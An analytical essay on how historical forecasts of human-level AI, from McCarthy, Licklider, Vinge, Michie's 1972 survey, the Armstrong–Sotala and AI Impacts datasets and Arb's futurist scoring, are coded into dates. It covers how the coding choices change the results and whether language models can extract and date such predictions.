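One sentence can therefore produce 2027, 2079 or 2229. The single-date rule uses the midpoint of a range, which in ordinary usage means 2229. It would be better to choose one type of midpoint before looking at any rows and use it for all of them. Otherwise, a coder working in 2026 may prefer 2027 because it is close to many current forecasts, which would be choosing a method by its result.

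The two-bound rule gives a maxIY of 1982 and a minPY of 2477. Both fit McCarthy's words, but together they barely constrain his median. The minPY would also raise the average of any small dataset. The best row for McCarthy has these two bounds and leaves the single-date field blank.

McCarthy's remark is missing from the collection that AI Impacts recoded. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts in it made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. McCarthy rejected that approach, and in his 2004 slides he denied that another thousandfold increase in speed would be enough. People who trust a trend line can easily name a year, so a dataset of dates will tend to include them and leave out people who think the date depends on an unpredictable discovery.

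### Licklider's "10 or 500"

J.C.R. Licklider gave a similarly wide range, but he also gave a central number. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) argued for close partnerships between people and computers. Licklider started from the Air Force study group's estimate that machines could do much military thinking alone by 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, and he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

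If the partnership began in 1965, it could end in 1975, 1980 or 2465. Neither midpoint of "10 or 500" is useful here, because the arithmetic midpoint is 255 years and the geometric midpoint is about 71, while Licklider started from 15. The single date is still the study group's 1980, and Licklider's qualification can go in a note under his own name.

Licklider probably expected a longer wait than the group's 20 years, because he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking "in the distant future", after "a fairly long interim" of partnership. He didn't need to settle the date, because his argument for building the partnership holds whether it lasts ten years or 500.

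### What Vinge wrote in 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted an event he called the Singularity, when technology creates intelligence greater than human and progress runs beyond our control. He expected this intelligence "during the next thirty years". Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so Vinge added dates to avoid "relative-time ambiguity": "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

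This correction is unusually careful because 2030 stays the same in every edition, whereas a reader who meets "within thirty years" in a reprint may count from the wrong year, as happened with Simon's forecast. But 2030 doesn't quite match the phrase it was meant to clarify, since thirty years from 1993 is 2023. In the essay's abstract, Vinge makes an even weaker claim, predicting only that the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years. Those means could exist before anyone uses them.

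Later in the essay, Vinge wished he could view these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty". That is the closest he came to a central guess, although he was making a rhetorical point. The table lists the single dates a coder could take from the essay.

| Words coded | Single date | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|
| "Thirty years", end-date reading | 2023 | 30 |
| "Thirty years", range reading | 2008 | 15 |
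| 2005 to 2030, arithmetic midpoint | 2017 | 24 |
| 2005 to 2030, ratio midpoint | 2014 | 21 |
| "Twenty" years | 2013 | 20 |

The single-date rule gives 2017 if the coder uses the two years Vinge named. For superhuman intelligence, the two-bound rule gives a maxIY of 2004, the last year before his range starts. The minPY is 2023 if his belief about the next thirty years still counts, or 2030 if the later sentence replaces it. The forecast has already failed if the coder uses 2023, but it is still open if the coder uses 2030.

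Summaries tend to omit the lower limit. An archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, has Vinge predicting the event "some time before 2030", which would also fit a forecast of 1995.

Vinge still considered the range reasonable in a note he added to the essay in 2003, which appears in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). That restatement came a decade after the original, so it may just qualify for its own row under the ten-year rule. The arithmetic midpoint is still 2017, but the horizon falls from 24 years to 14, or to four if a coder uses the book's publication date.

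### How much chance "surprised" leaves outside the range

Vinge's sentence gives the limits of a range. The midpoint is his median only if he thought the event equally likely to fall in either half of the range, and equally likely to come before the range or after it. He didn't say how unlikely an event has to be to surprise him.

*Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, shows how loosely people use such wording. In 1951 Kent and his colleagues agreed to describe an invasion of Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent suggested fixed meanings for several phrases, including about 7% for "almost certainly not" and about 30% for "probably not". Vinge's "surprised" could plausibly mean either probability.

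The table applies Kent's two figures to Vinge's range, with equal weight per year inside it and medians rounded down.

| Before 2005 | After 2030 or never | Inside the range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 86% | 2017 |
| 7% | 30% | 63% | 2022 |
| 30% | 7% | 63% | 2012 |

If each side of the range had 30%, only 40% would remain inside it, and Vinge would have expected to be surprised. So the total outside must be below 50%, and on these figures it is between 14% and 37%.

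The row with a median of 2022 is probably closest to Vinge's view, because he took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. He noted that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be ten billion times too weak and hardware might stop improving before it caught up. His sentence about surprise doesn't literally cover this case, because an event that never occurs doesn't occur after 2030. A coder who wants an unconditional median must therefore add some probability for "never", which moves the date later.

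### Superhuman intelligence coded as human-level AI

In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong treated dates for superintelligent AI as dates for human-level AI, so Vinge's 2017 would go into the dataset unchanged. Vinge gave some support for this, as he thought that if people could create human equivalence in a machine, more intelligent beings would follow shortly. But his 2003 notes describe two kinds of transition to superhuman control, one taking a few hundred hours and the other taking decades or even more than a century. The unchanged date is a good substitute if the gap between human-level and superhuman AI is a matter of hours. If the gap is ten years, superhuman AI in 2017 would mean human-level AI in 2007.

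A more serious problem is that Vinge's event doesn't have to involve AI. He listed four ways to reach it: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human mind. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach it than pure AI. If people had used implants to become superhumanly intelligent in 2015, his forecast would have come true without any machine that matched a human by itself.

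Vinge wrote that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to 40 years from matching the brain's raw power, or between 2002 and 2032. He expected self-aware machines only after hardware had gone substantially beyond that point. If hardware caught up late in that period, self-aware machines would arrive after his 2030 limit, but one of the other routes could still meet it.

So Vinge's forecast does not support a minPY for human-level AI, unlike Good's forecasts of an ultraintelligent machine. As with Good, the maxIY can't be used for human-level AI either, so a strict coder should leave both bounds empty. A more relaxed coder can enter a minPY of 2030 and mark it as approximate, because Vinge discussed machines at length and based his forecast mainly on the trend in computer hardware.

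## The same collection coded twice: Armstrong and Sotala, then AI Impacts

A coder can get five different dates out of Vinge's essay and has to make similar choices for every other forecast in a study. Readers usually see only the finished graph. The collection Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled is unusual because two groups coded it under different rules, in 2012 and 2015, and both put their spreadsheets online. Anyone can compare the results to see how much the summary dates depend on the coders.

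### From 257 statements to 95 dates

Many of the 257 statements that Wang and Potter found contain no date, because Armstrong and Sotala defined a prediction as anything that changes what people should expect. They accepted conditional scenarios, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy. They also accepted plans for building AI and general claims about the field, such as the claim that nobody can build AI without a new understanding of epistemology (the theory of knowledge). Only 95 of the statements gave a timeline for human-level AI, so the analysis of dates left out the other 162.

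Armstrong assigned all 95 dates himself, using the single-date rule. Having one coder probably made the dates more consistent, but left no second set to check them against. If two people had coded the statements separately, how often they disagreed would have shown how much the graph depended on personal judgment. AI Impacts later recoded the statements with the two-bound rule, so its results can't show whether someone else would have applied Armstrong's rule as he did.

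The dates were very spread out. Seven fell after 2100, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts were predicting poorly. That is reasonable, since people who knew something useful about the date should agree more closely. But some of the spread could come from the coding, since the choice between the range reading and the end-date reading can move a distant date by decades.

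### The cluster at 16 to 25 years

The forecasts gave some support to the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Among those Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) among those they classed as non-expert. They considered the expert result weak evidence that experts prefer to put AI at about that distance. They were more troubled that the two groups looked almost identical, because this suggested that experts and non-experts were guessing in the same way.

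Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts relied on a column that they had misread as recording expertise, when it recorded the basis of each forecast. Grace noticed that the paper counted 62 experts and that exactly 62 rows had "expert authority", one of eight possible entries, in that column. Both men agreed that they had made a mistake. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because different rows gave different bases for their forecasts. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter had rows in the non-expert group. Grace judged that only about ten of the 95 rows were obviously in the wrong group, but that was enough to make the result unreliable. Labeling the column "basis of forecast" and recording expertise separately would probably have prevented the error.

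The cluster doesn't depend on who was classed as an expert. Across both groups, 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) had horizons of 16 to 25 years. But whether a forecast falls in this window can depend on how it was coded. The window in the joke starts at 15 years, while the count starts at 16, so a forecast of AI in exactly 15 years is left out. "Within thirty years" is also left out under the range reading, because its midpoint is 15 years away. "Within forty years" is counted under the range reading, at 20 years, but not under the end-date reading. Some of the dates in the cluster may therefore be midpoints that the speakers never had in mind.

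Later writers have also described the cluster loosely. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a report on their own survey of experts, that forecasts tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", and linked to the collection in a footnote. Twenty-five years is the far edge of the window that Armstrong and Sotala counted, not its center.

### What AI Impacts changed

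Before applying its own rule, AI Impacts edited the rows. It made these changes:

- It removed the summary results of large surveys, because a survey median seemed too different from one person's public statement.
- It removed duplicates, where the same forecast had entered the collection from two sources.
- It removed forecasts that the same person had made less than ten years apart.
- It removed data that seemed to come from a biased search, if it could not correct the bias.
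- It removed statements that did not seem to be about general AI.
- It added forecasts that the collection had missed, and corrected some typing errors.

A biased search can distort a collection even when every row in it is accurate. Someone who looks for embarrassing old forecasts, for example, will find only early dates, because forecasts for the distant future cannot have failed yet.

These changes reduced the 95 rows to 65. AI Impacts kept the deleted rows on a separate sheet, most of them with an explanation, so a reader who disagrees can put them back. It also continued to edit the data and warned that the spreadsheet might no longer match its published description, so anyone who uses the collection should record which version they have.

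The table gives the results of both codings.

| Rows | Rule | Mean year | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 95 | Single date | 2040 | 2030 |
| Revised 65 | Single date | 2046 | 2030 |
| Revised 65 | Two-bound, minPY | 2067 | 2037 |
| Revised 65 | Two-bound, maxIY | 2067 | 2033 |

With Armstrong's dates, the original and revised rows both have a median of 2030. The minPY median is 2037, so the seven-year difference comes from the change of rule, not from better data. The mean is more sensitive to the choice of rows. It rose by six years when AI Impacts revised them and by another 21 when it changed the rule.

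The six-year rise implies that the deleted rows had earlier dates than the rest. If AI Impacts had only deleted rows, the 30 it deleted would have averaged about 2027.

The median may have stayed the same because the effects of some deletions cancelled out. Surveys tend to give later dates than public statements, so removing surveys probably made the collection's dates earlier. Removing repeat forecasts may have made them later, if people who forecast often are more optimistic than people who do it once.

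The rule's effect is also hard to isolate completely. A minPY median covers only the statements that imply a minPY, and the group sizes AI Impacts reports add up to 59, not 65. Changing the rule therefore changed which statements counted as well as how the coders dated them. AI Impacts also gives no minPY or maxIY results for the original 95 rows, so we can't tell from the table whether the new rule would have had the same effect on them.

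The means are a poor guide to what forecasters thought, and AI Impacts calls its own means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates dominate them. Changing the date for a single statement, such as "obviously before 3000", from 2500 to 3000 would raise the mean of 65 rows by almost eight years. Three such changes would raise it by 23 years, more than the difference in the table, without moving the median.

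AI Impacts did not repeat Armstrong and Sotala's tests on the revised rows, but it did check whether older people give shorter horizons, as the Maes–Garreau law implies. The correlation between age and horizon was −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala had also found little support for the law with their own coding.

The 16-to-25-year cluster looks weaker after the revision. When Grace reported the labelling error, Armstrong made a new chart from the edited data, and Grace published his figures. In them, 36% of forecasts fall 10 to 25 years ahead, the same share that fell 16 to 25 years ahead in the original coding. That share is now spread over three of the chart's five-year bars instead of two, so the forecasts are less concentrated. Armstrong still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in most groups. His chart seems to use both the new rows and the new rule, so either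 could explain the change.

### How many rows a survey of 67 people should have

Removing surveys matters most for the early years of AI, when there were few public forecasts and one large poll, the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists. Donald Michie, who headed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He reported how many years the respondents expected to wait for a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". He presented their answers as samples of subjective opinion because he thought there was no objective basis for a forecast.

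AI Impacts' page on the poll, *Michie Survey*, left open whether Michie had run it himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found that he had, using the records of a meeting Michie organized at Lake Como in June 1972. Michie surveyed the participants on the first day and again on the last, with a scale that ran from five to fifty years. He later sent the same survey to the 67 computer scientists and published their answers.

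According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50 (the total is 101% because of rounding). If the 32% all meant exactly 50 years, the median is 50 years, which gives 2022. If their answers covered the whole range from 20 to 50 years, the coder has to estimate where in it the median falls:

- By 20 years, the running total is 27%, so the median needs another 23 percentage points.
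- The next group contains 32 points, and 23 / 32 is about 72%.
- The median is therefore 72% of the way from 20 to 50 years, or 20 + 0.72 × 30, which is about 42 years.

This calculation assumes that answers are spread evenly over the years in the range. If each doubling of the wait gets equal weight instead, as in the calculation for McCarthy, the median is about 39 years.

A reading between these and 50 years is also possible. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that the survey seems to have had only five options (5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years), and suggests that some people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If everyone chose the nearest option, an answer of 50 would mean about 35 to 50 years.

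| What an answer of "50 years" means | Median wait | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 years | 50 years | 2022 |
| 35 to 50 years, spread evenly | 46 years | 2018 |
| 20 to 50 years, spread evenly | 42 years | 2014 |
| 20 to 50 years, equal weight per doubling | 39 years | 2011 |

The number of respondents is uncertain too. Michie gives 67 for the whole poll, while Grace gives 63. Müller and Bostrom list the results for the five options as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%. These add up to 62%, so they are probably counts of people, not percentages. Muehlhauser's percentages fit a total of 60, made up of 16, 19 and 25 people. Some of the 67 may have skipped this question, since Michie refers to "those replying" when describing another one.

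These differences hardly affect the median. If Müller and Bostrom's numbers are counts of people, spreading the answers evenly gives a median of about 40 years instead of 42. Misreading the numbers as percentages would matter much more. Only 37% of respondents would then seem to expect AI within 50 years, and a coder who assumed that everyone else expected a longer wait would put the median after 2022.

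The coder also has to decide how many rows the poll should have. Under the single-date rule it has one, because Armstrong used the median expert's date. But Grace discovered that the original collection had entered it twice, the second time crediting the survey to Oscar Firschein and Stephen Coles, who had mentioned Michie's results in their own paper. The two entries were among only 13 in the collection from before 1980.

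Replacing the two entries with a row for each of the 62 respondents would create the opposite problem. The dataset would grow from 95 rows to 155, with 40% of them from one questionnaire. The 25 people who answered "more than 50 years" would have a maxIY of 2022 but no minPY, and the single-date rule has no good way to include them. If the coder dropped them and spread the remaining answers evenly within their ranges, the median wait would fall from about 42 years to 22, because only the most skeptical respondents would be missing.

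AI Impacts chose not to enter surveys in its dataset, so the only forecasts it has from before 1980 are six with short horizons, which makes the early forecasts look very optimistic. Yet almost three-quarters of the respondents to Michie's survey expected to wait more than 20 years. Grace argues that if everyone else at the time disagreed with these respondents, the others would be the outliers, since the survey covered far more people. She also notes that the survey's median of 50 years is longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys.

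The poll is good evidence that most computer scientists were not extremely optimistic by 1972. It is weaker evidence about the years around 1960, when Simon and Minsky made their best-known forecasts, because the respondents had since seen another decade of slow progress. Grace accepts that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days. Some of Michie's respondents also worked close to the field rather than in it, and may have been more skeptical than AI researchers.

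It is best to keep the poll in a separate table, with the number of people who gave each answer. A single row dated 2022 now counts as a failed forecast, because nobody had built human-level AI by then, even though the 42% who answered "more than 50 years" were right.

### Who the 65 forecasters are

After this editing, the collection still came from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts into four groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971, and 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists about the future of technology. Another 23 came from Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012, and Muehlhauser labelled 29 "other".

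These numbers add up to 75, so at least one of them is wrong. The error is most likely in the last group, "other", which should probably be 19 instead of 29. The total would then be 65, and the three named groups would supply 46 of those forecasts, or 71%, which matches Muehlhauser's figure of about 70% elsewhere on the page. With 29 forecasts in "other", their share would be only 61%.

Kruel's interviewees included a mathematician, a historian and a neurobiologist, but he asked them more or less the same questions within about two years, so Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the series as a survey. AI Impacts also placed the interviews somewhere between surveys and statements. It removed surveys from the collection but kept these answers, which make up more than a third of the revised rows.

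The people who searched for forecasts also had connections to many of those who made them. MIRI, which paid for the search, had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, belonged to the group of 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. He came across several suitable ones that were missing from the collection.

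The choice of forecasters matters because different groups expected AI at very different times. AI Impacts sorted them by field, separating AGI researchers from other AI researchers. The table gives AI Impacts' medians for forecasts made since 2000 and the percentages from Armstrong's new chart, which seems to also include earlier forecasts.

| Group | Median minPY, since 2000 | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
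|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The median forecast from AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon have a stronger reason to work on it, so the field may attract optimists, and the gap doesn't show that either group knew more. AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 forecasts since 2000 that have a minPY, almost as many as the 16 from other AI researchers, although AGI was then a small specialty. A collection that matched the real proportions would probably have a later median. The figures for "others" are too uncertain to interpret because that group made only six forecasts after 2000. The 13% in the table could be one forecast out of eight.

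AI Impacts also compared the public statements with seven sets of survey results from roughly similar people. Four comparisons gave a single figure for the difference. In three of these, the survey median was 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, and in the fourth it was two years earlier. The other three survey medians fell within the range expected from the statements. AI Impacts concluded that survey dates are about a decade later than those in public statements, as one would expect if people with exciting forecasts are more likely to publish them.

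That estimate is rough, partly because the groups are small. Two of the seven comparisons also use Kruel's interviews as the survey, even though those interviews are among the statements. Another involves AI@50, a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. AI Impacts gives the AI@50 median as 2056, within the expected range of 2051 to 2062.

Müller and Bostrom obtained the full results from the conference organizers. When asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 23 of 123 people chose 50 years or less, 50 chose more than 50 years, and 50 chose "never". The median answer was therefore "more than 50 years". AI Impacts' date of 2056 is 50 years after the conference, so it seems to be the start of that open-ended answer. If so, it is a maxIY in a table of minPY dates, and the conference's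 median could be far later than anything in the expected range.

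## Statements with no date: drop them, fill them in, or ask a language model

A graph of forecast dates cannot include the 50 of 123 respondents at AI@50 who answered "never", because their answer contains no year. Leaving them out raises the share who expected success within 50 years from 19% to 32%.

Many public statements also give no year. Some deny that AI will ever exist, and others predict it without saying when. A coder can drop these statements, fill in a date by formula, or ask a language model to choose one.

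### Dropping them

Some of the 162 statements that Armstrong and Sotala left out of their graphs were claims that AI is impossible, such as the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies.

Armstrong noticed that no forecast from before the 1990s had a horizon of more than 50 years, which makes all the early forecasters look optimistic. He explained that in the early days of computing, people were very willing to call AI impossible, which gave him no date to plot. Later skeptics seemed a little more likely to say that AI would take a century or two, so they did appear on the graph.

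Suppose ten people made statements in 1965 and another ten in 2005. In each year, six of the ten gave horizons of 10, 15, 20, 20, 25 and 30 years. The other four were skeptics who said "never" in 1965 and "in 150 years" in 2005.

| | 1965, "never" dropped | 1965, "never" ranked after every date | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements counted | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Median horizon | 20 years | 27.5 years | 27.5 years |
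| Mean horizon | 20 years | No value | 72 years |

If the coder drops the "nevers", the mean horizon seems to rise from 20 years to 72, although the skeptics have only become slightly less skeptical. Ranking "never" after every date removes the difference in medians without making the coder invent a year, as long as fewer than half the speakers say "never". If more than half do, the median is "never", and the coder should report that.

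The two-bound rule can handle these statements if the coder can enter "never" as the maxIY. Someone who says "never" implies that AI is improbable in every year, so there is no last improbable year to enter.

Dropping skeptics also makes the early forecasters' record look worse. By 2012, every forecast of human-level AI whose deadline had passed had failed. A claim that AI is impossible can't be proved wrong until somebody builds it, so counting only dated statements leaves out the people who had not yet been wrong.

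A forecast of "never" still has to be about a particular milestone, though. Someone who thinks that computers can't think without bodies might accept that a robot could think, or that a computer could do all human office work without really thinking. Neither view rules out human-level AI as the datasets define it. Other statements among the 162, such as plans for building AI, imply nothing about when or whether it will arrive, so dropping them does no harm.

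### Filling in an average

Arb Research kept undated statements when it scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022). Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the report to find out whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. Arb used only the writers' nonfiction and collected 475 files, about a third of what the three had published.

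Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally gave an author's undated predictions the average horizon of that author's dated ones. In Arb's spreadsheet, for example, undated remarks that Clarke made in 1960 get the year 1997, a horizon of 37 years.

Karnofsky doesn't say exactly how many rows Arb filled in. His main tables cover 458 predictions, so if "most" applies to those too, Arb supplied the horizon for more than 229 of them.

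Filling in an average leaves the mean unchanged but shrinks the spread. If a fraction *f* of the rows have real dates, the standard deviation after filling is √*f* times what it was. Suppose an author made five dated predictions, with horizons of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 75 years, and ten undated ones. The coder enters the average of the five, 37 years, for each of the ten undated predictions.

| | Five dated predictions | All fifteen after filling |
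|---|---|---|
| Mean horizon | 37 years | 37 years |
| Median horizon | 30 years | 37 years |
| Standard deviation | 23 years | 13 years |

The author now seems to have consistently looked 37 years ahead, but none of the real dates is 37 years away.

Filling in undated statements with their author's average makes any test that sorts forecasts by horizon unreliable, because all of that author's filled rows get the same horizon. Karnofsky looked only at predictions 30 or more years ahead and remarked that very few in the dataset were shorter. Clarke's undated remarks pass that cutoff because his average was 37 years, but an average of 29 would have excluded them all.

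If Armstrong and Sotala had filled in the 162 undated statements in their collection with an average of 16 to 25 years, the share of forecasts in that window would have risen from 36% to 76%. An average outside that window would have lowered the share to 13%. Either way, people who had called AI impossible would have been recorded as predicting when it would arrive.

A filled-in date can also decide whether a prediction failed. In 1960 Clarke wrote that the time would "certainly come" when surgeons could operate on patients a world away. Arb assigned this prediction the year 1997 and scored it as wrong, noting that remote surgery is "rare and dodgy". But Clarke had set no deadline, so the prediction could still come true.

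Arb also took dates from a book's title, using 2019 for many of the predictions in Clarke's 1986 book *July 20, 2019*, which describes life on that day. That date is reasonable for one of the few predictions about human-level AI, that machines in 2019 would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities", which Arb scored as "not right but not totally wrong". The date makes less sense for a remark that 8mm video would be the home-movie medium "of the near future". Arb marked this correct, with a horizon of 33 years. It was true of the 1990s, but by 2019 people were filming on their phones. A study of long-range forecasting would therefore count the remark as a correct 33-year forecast, although Clarke was probably looking only five or ten years ahead.

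Arb mainly wanted to find out how often the writers were right, and a rough horizon may be enough for that. The spreadsheet has separate columns for target years and imputed (filled-in) years, so anyone can remove the averages. The 2019 dates are harder to remove because they are in the target column, where they look like dates Clarke gave for each remark.

Karnofsky also reports results for a stricter group, the 25 of the 458 predictions that were difficult, about technology and definitely dated. Asimov's success rate is 83% in this group and 44% overall, but the 83% comes from only six predictions, five of them right, and leaves out four that were too ambiguous to count. The group also differs from the rest in subject and difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that he did better when he named a year.

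A coder who must fill in missing dates could draw them at random from the author's dated predictions, repeat this many times and report how much the results vary. This keeps the spread of dates realistic, but it assumes that people who give no date expect the same wait as people who give one. People may well leave out a date because they expect a longer wait or have no idea how long it will be.

### Leaving out hedged and vague claims

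In 1960 Clarke said that "we may one day have machines" that build solid objects from the atoms up, and Arb also counted this as a correct prediction, of 3D printing. The software engineer Dan Luu, who checked the records of well-known futurists, would have left it out. When he scored a 1997 book by the physicist Michio Kaku, he skipped the many predictions that something "may" happen, since such a statement is true whether or not the event occurs. Of the other predictions in the part of the book he read, Luu judged 3% correct.

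Luu is right that nobody can mark a single "may" as a hit or a miss. But he also lists excessive certainty among the futurists' common errors. If a coder removes every statement in which a writer admitted doubt, the remaining statements will make the writer look more certain than he was.

Coders can't score hedged statements one at a time, but a group of them can still be informative. Suppose a book contains 40 predictions with "may" and 40 with "will", and 12 of the "may" predictions and 30 of the "will" predictions come true. The author evidently used the two words for different degrees of belief, and used them well. If 12 came true in each group, the hedges meant nothing. Coders should therefore keep hedged statements in the dataset and leave the probability field empty.

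Because Luu is strict about dates and vagueness, his scores leave out some of the best forecasting he found. He judged the futurist John Naisbitt too vague to score, apart from one concrete prediction, which was wrong. That would make Naisbitt's accuracy 0%, although Luu thought his general picture of the future was better than that of almost any other futurist he examined. Luu was even more impressed by memos that Microsoft's leaders wrote about the internet in the 1990s, but he gave them no percentage because they had no clear timelines.

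Luu also shows how much a score depends on how literally one reads the predictions. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu gives him 4.5 out of nine as written, but seven or eight if getting the general direction right is enough. The literal score is more useful for a study of dates, because a prediction can get the direction right and still miss the year by decades.

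### Asking a language model

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of which went to collecting the texts. In 2025, Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether language models could find the predictions in a text and score them. Spicer did not try to automate the collecting.

The test used a newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in it, depending on the run, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, varied less and found 12 to 17. In a dataset with one row per prediction, Asimov's weight could therefore almost triple from one run to the next. Giving each person the same total weight, as with Good's four forecasts, would reduce this effect.

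Spicer then compared one typical run with Arb's rows for the same article.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Predictions Arb found | 14 |
| Predictions the model found | 15 |
| Arb's predictions that the model also found | 10 |
| Of those, given the same score | 7 |
| Arb's predictions that the model missed | 4 |

All 15 of the model's predictions matched something in Arb's set, though the model sometimes split one of Arb's predictions into several. It missed four of Arb's predictions: two about birth rates, one about a space station and one about a return to the moon. Spicer suspects that it classed the first two as unrelated to technology and merged the other two with similar space predictions.

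The model found and scored half of Arb's 14 predictions the way Arb had. That may slightly overstate its performance, since Spicer had adjusted the prompt to bring the scores closer to Arb's. But Arb's scores are opinions too, so Arb may be wrong in some of the disagreements. Both models are well out of date, and newer ones would probably be more consistent.

Spicer did not report whether the model gave the predictions the same dates as Arb. Two prompts posted on GitHub under the name jonnyspicer show how a model might choose dates. The prompts seem to belong to a later trial, because the first uses a passage from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*.

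In the first prompt, the model has to find predictions about AI and give each one a "resolution year", the year when someone can check it. If the text has a timeframe such as "in 10 years", the model adds it to the source year, which the user supplies. Otherwise it should use its "best judgment" to pick a reasonable year. The table shows these instructions applied to some of the forecasts from earlier sections.

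| Statement | Source year supplied | Resolution year |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, "within twenty years" | 1960 | 1980 |
| Simon, "within twenty years" | 1965 (the reprint) | 1985 |
| Minsky, "within a generation" | 1967 | Model's judgment |
| McCarthy, "five to 500 years" | 1977 | Model's judgment |
| Minsky, "within our lifetime" | 1961 | Model's judgment |

The arithmetic in the first two rows amounts to the end-date reading, and a user who counts from the wrong edition will still get the wrong year. In the other three rows, the model has to make the same choices as a human coder, but its answer may contain only the prediction and the year, with no explanation. The prompt gives an added "confidence" field as an example of an invalid answer. The output therefore doesn't distinguish a year the speaker stated from one the model guessed, whereas Arb's spreadsheet has a separate column for imputed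 years.

The passage from Kokotajlo's scenario can also mislead a model. It predicts that in 2023, almost half of the people worried about AI risk will expect a "point of no return" by 2030. A model that enters "point of no return, 2030" has recorded those people's imagined forecast as Kokotajlo's own.

In the second prompt, jonnyspicer asks the model to look again for predictions it missed, including conditional ones and negative ones such as "X won't happen until...". This improves on methods that leave out skeptics. But a negative prediction gets a single resolution year like any other, so a program that reads only the years would treat "not until 2080" and "by 2080" as the same forecast.

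The second prompt is also inconsistent about undated statements. It rejects "Eventually AI will be very powerful" for having no timeline, but one of its examples of a valid prediction, that current methods won't be enough for full self-driving without far more data, has no timeline either. It also tells the model to use "conservative estimates" when the timing is uncertain, which is ambiguous because a conservative date is late to someone who doubts that AI is coming soon but early to someone preparing for its dangers.

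A better prompt would ask for the exact words about time, the earliest and latest years they allow, and whether the speaker or the model supplied each year. It would also let the model answer "no date". A model could then code a whole collection under several rules in an afternoon, whereas Armstrong coded his only once. Running the same model many times would show how much its guesses vary, but consistent guesses could still be wrong, since the model may make the same unsupported assumption every time.

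Writing new forecasts with clear dates is easier, and AI systems already do it well. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads news articles and company reports, searches the web and writes questions about future events. One question is whether at least eight F-16 Block 70 aircraft will physically arrive in Bulgaria by 11:59:59 pm on December 31, 2025. The researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions are clear enough to settle. A forecaster carefully checked 100 of them and had to cancel three, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data from being released. The researchers estimate that about 8% of questions are canceled on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

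Other experts were a little harder to please. They read 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

This success doesn't carry over to old statements. Bosse and colleagues required every question to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025, so their system never had to work out what date somebody else had in mind. It could also discard failed questions, and it kept only 1,499 of the 14,073 it drafted. Keeping only the clearest tenth of the historical statements would bias the dataset toward unusually precise people.

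### Due dates that the forecasters disputed

Recent forecasts raise the same problems as old ones, but the forecasters can object to how their statements are coded. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, posted on LessWrong under the name jessicata, collects forecasts made during 2025 and sorts them by the year when readers could check them.

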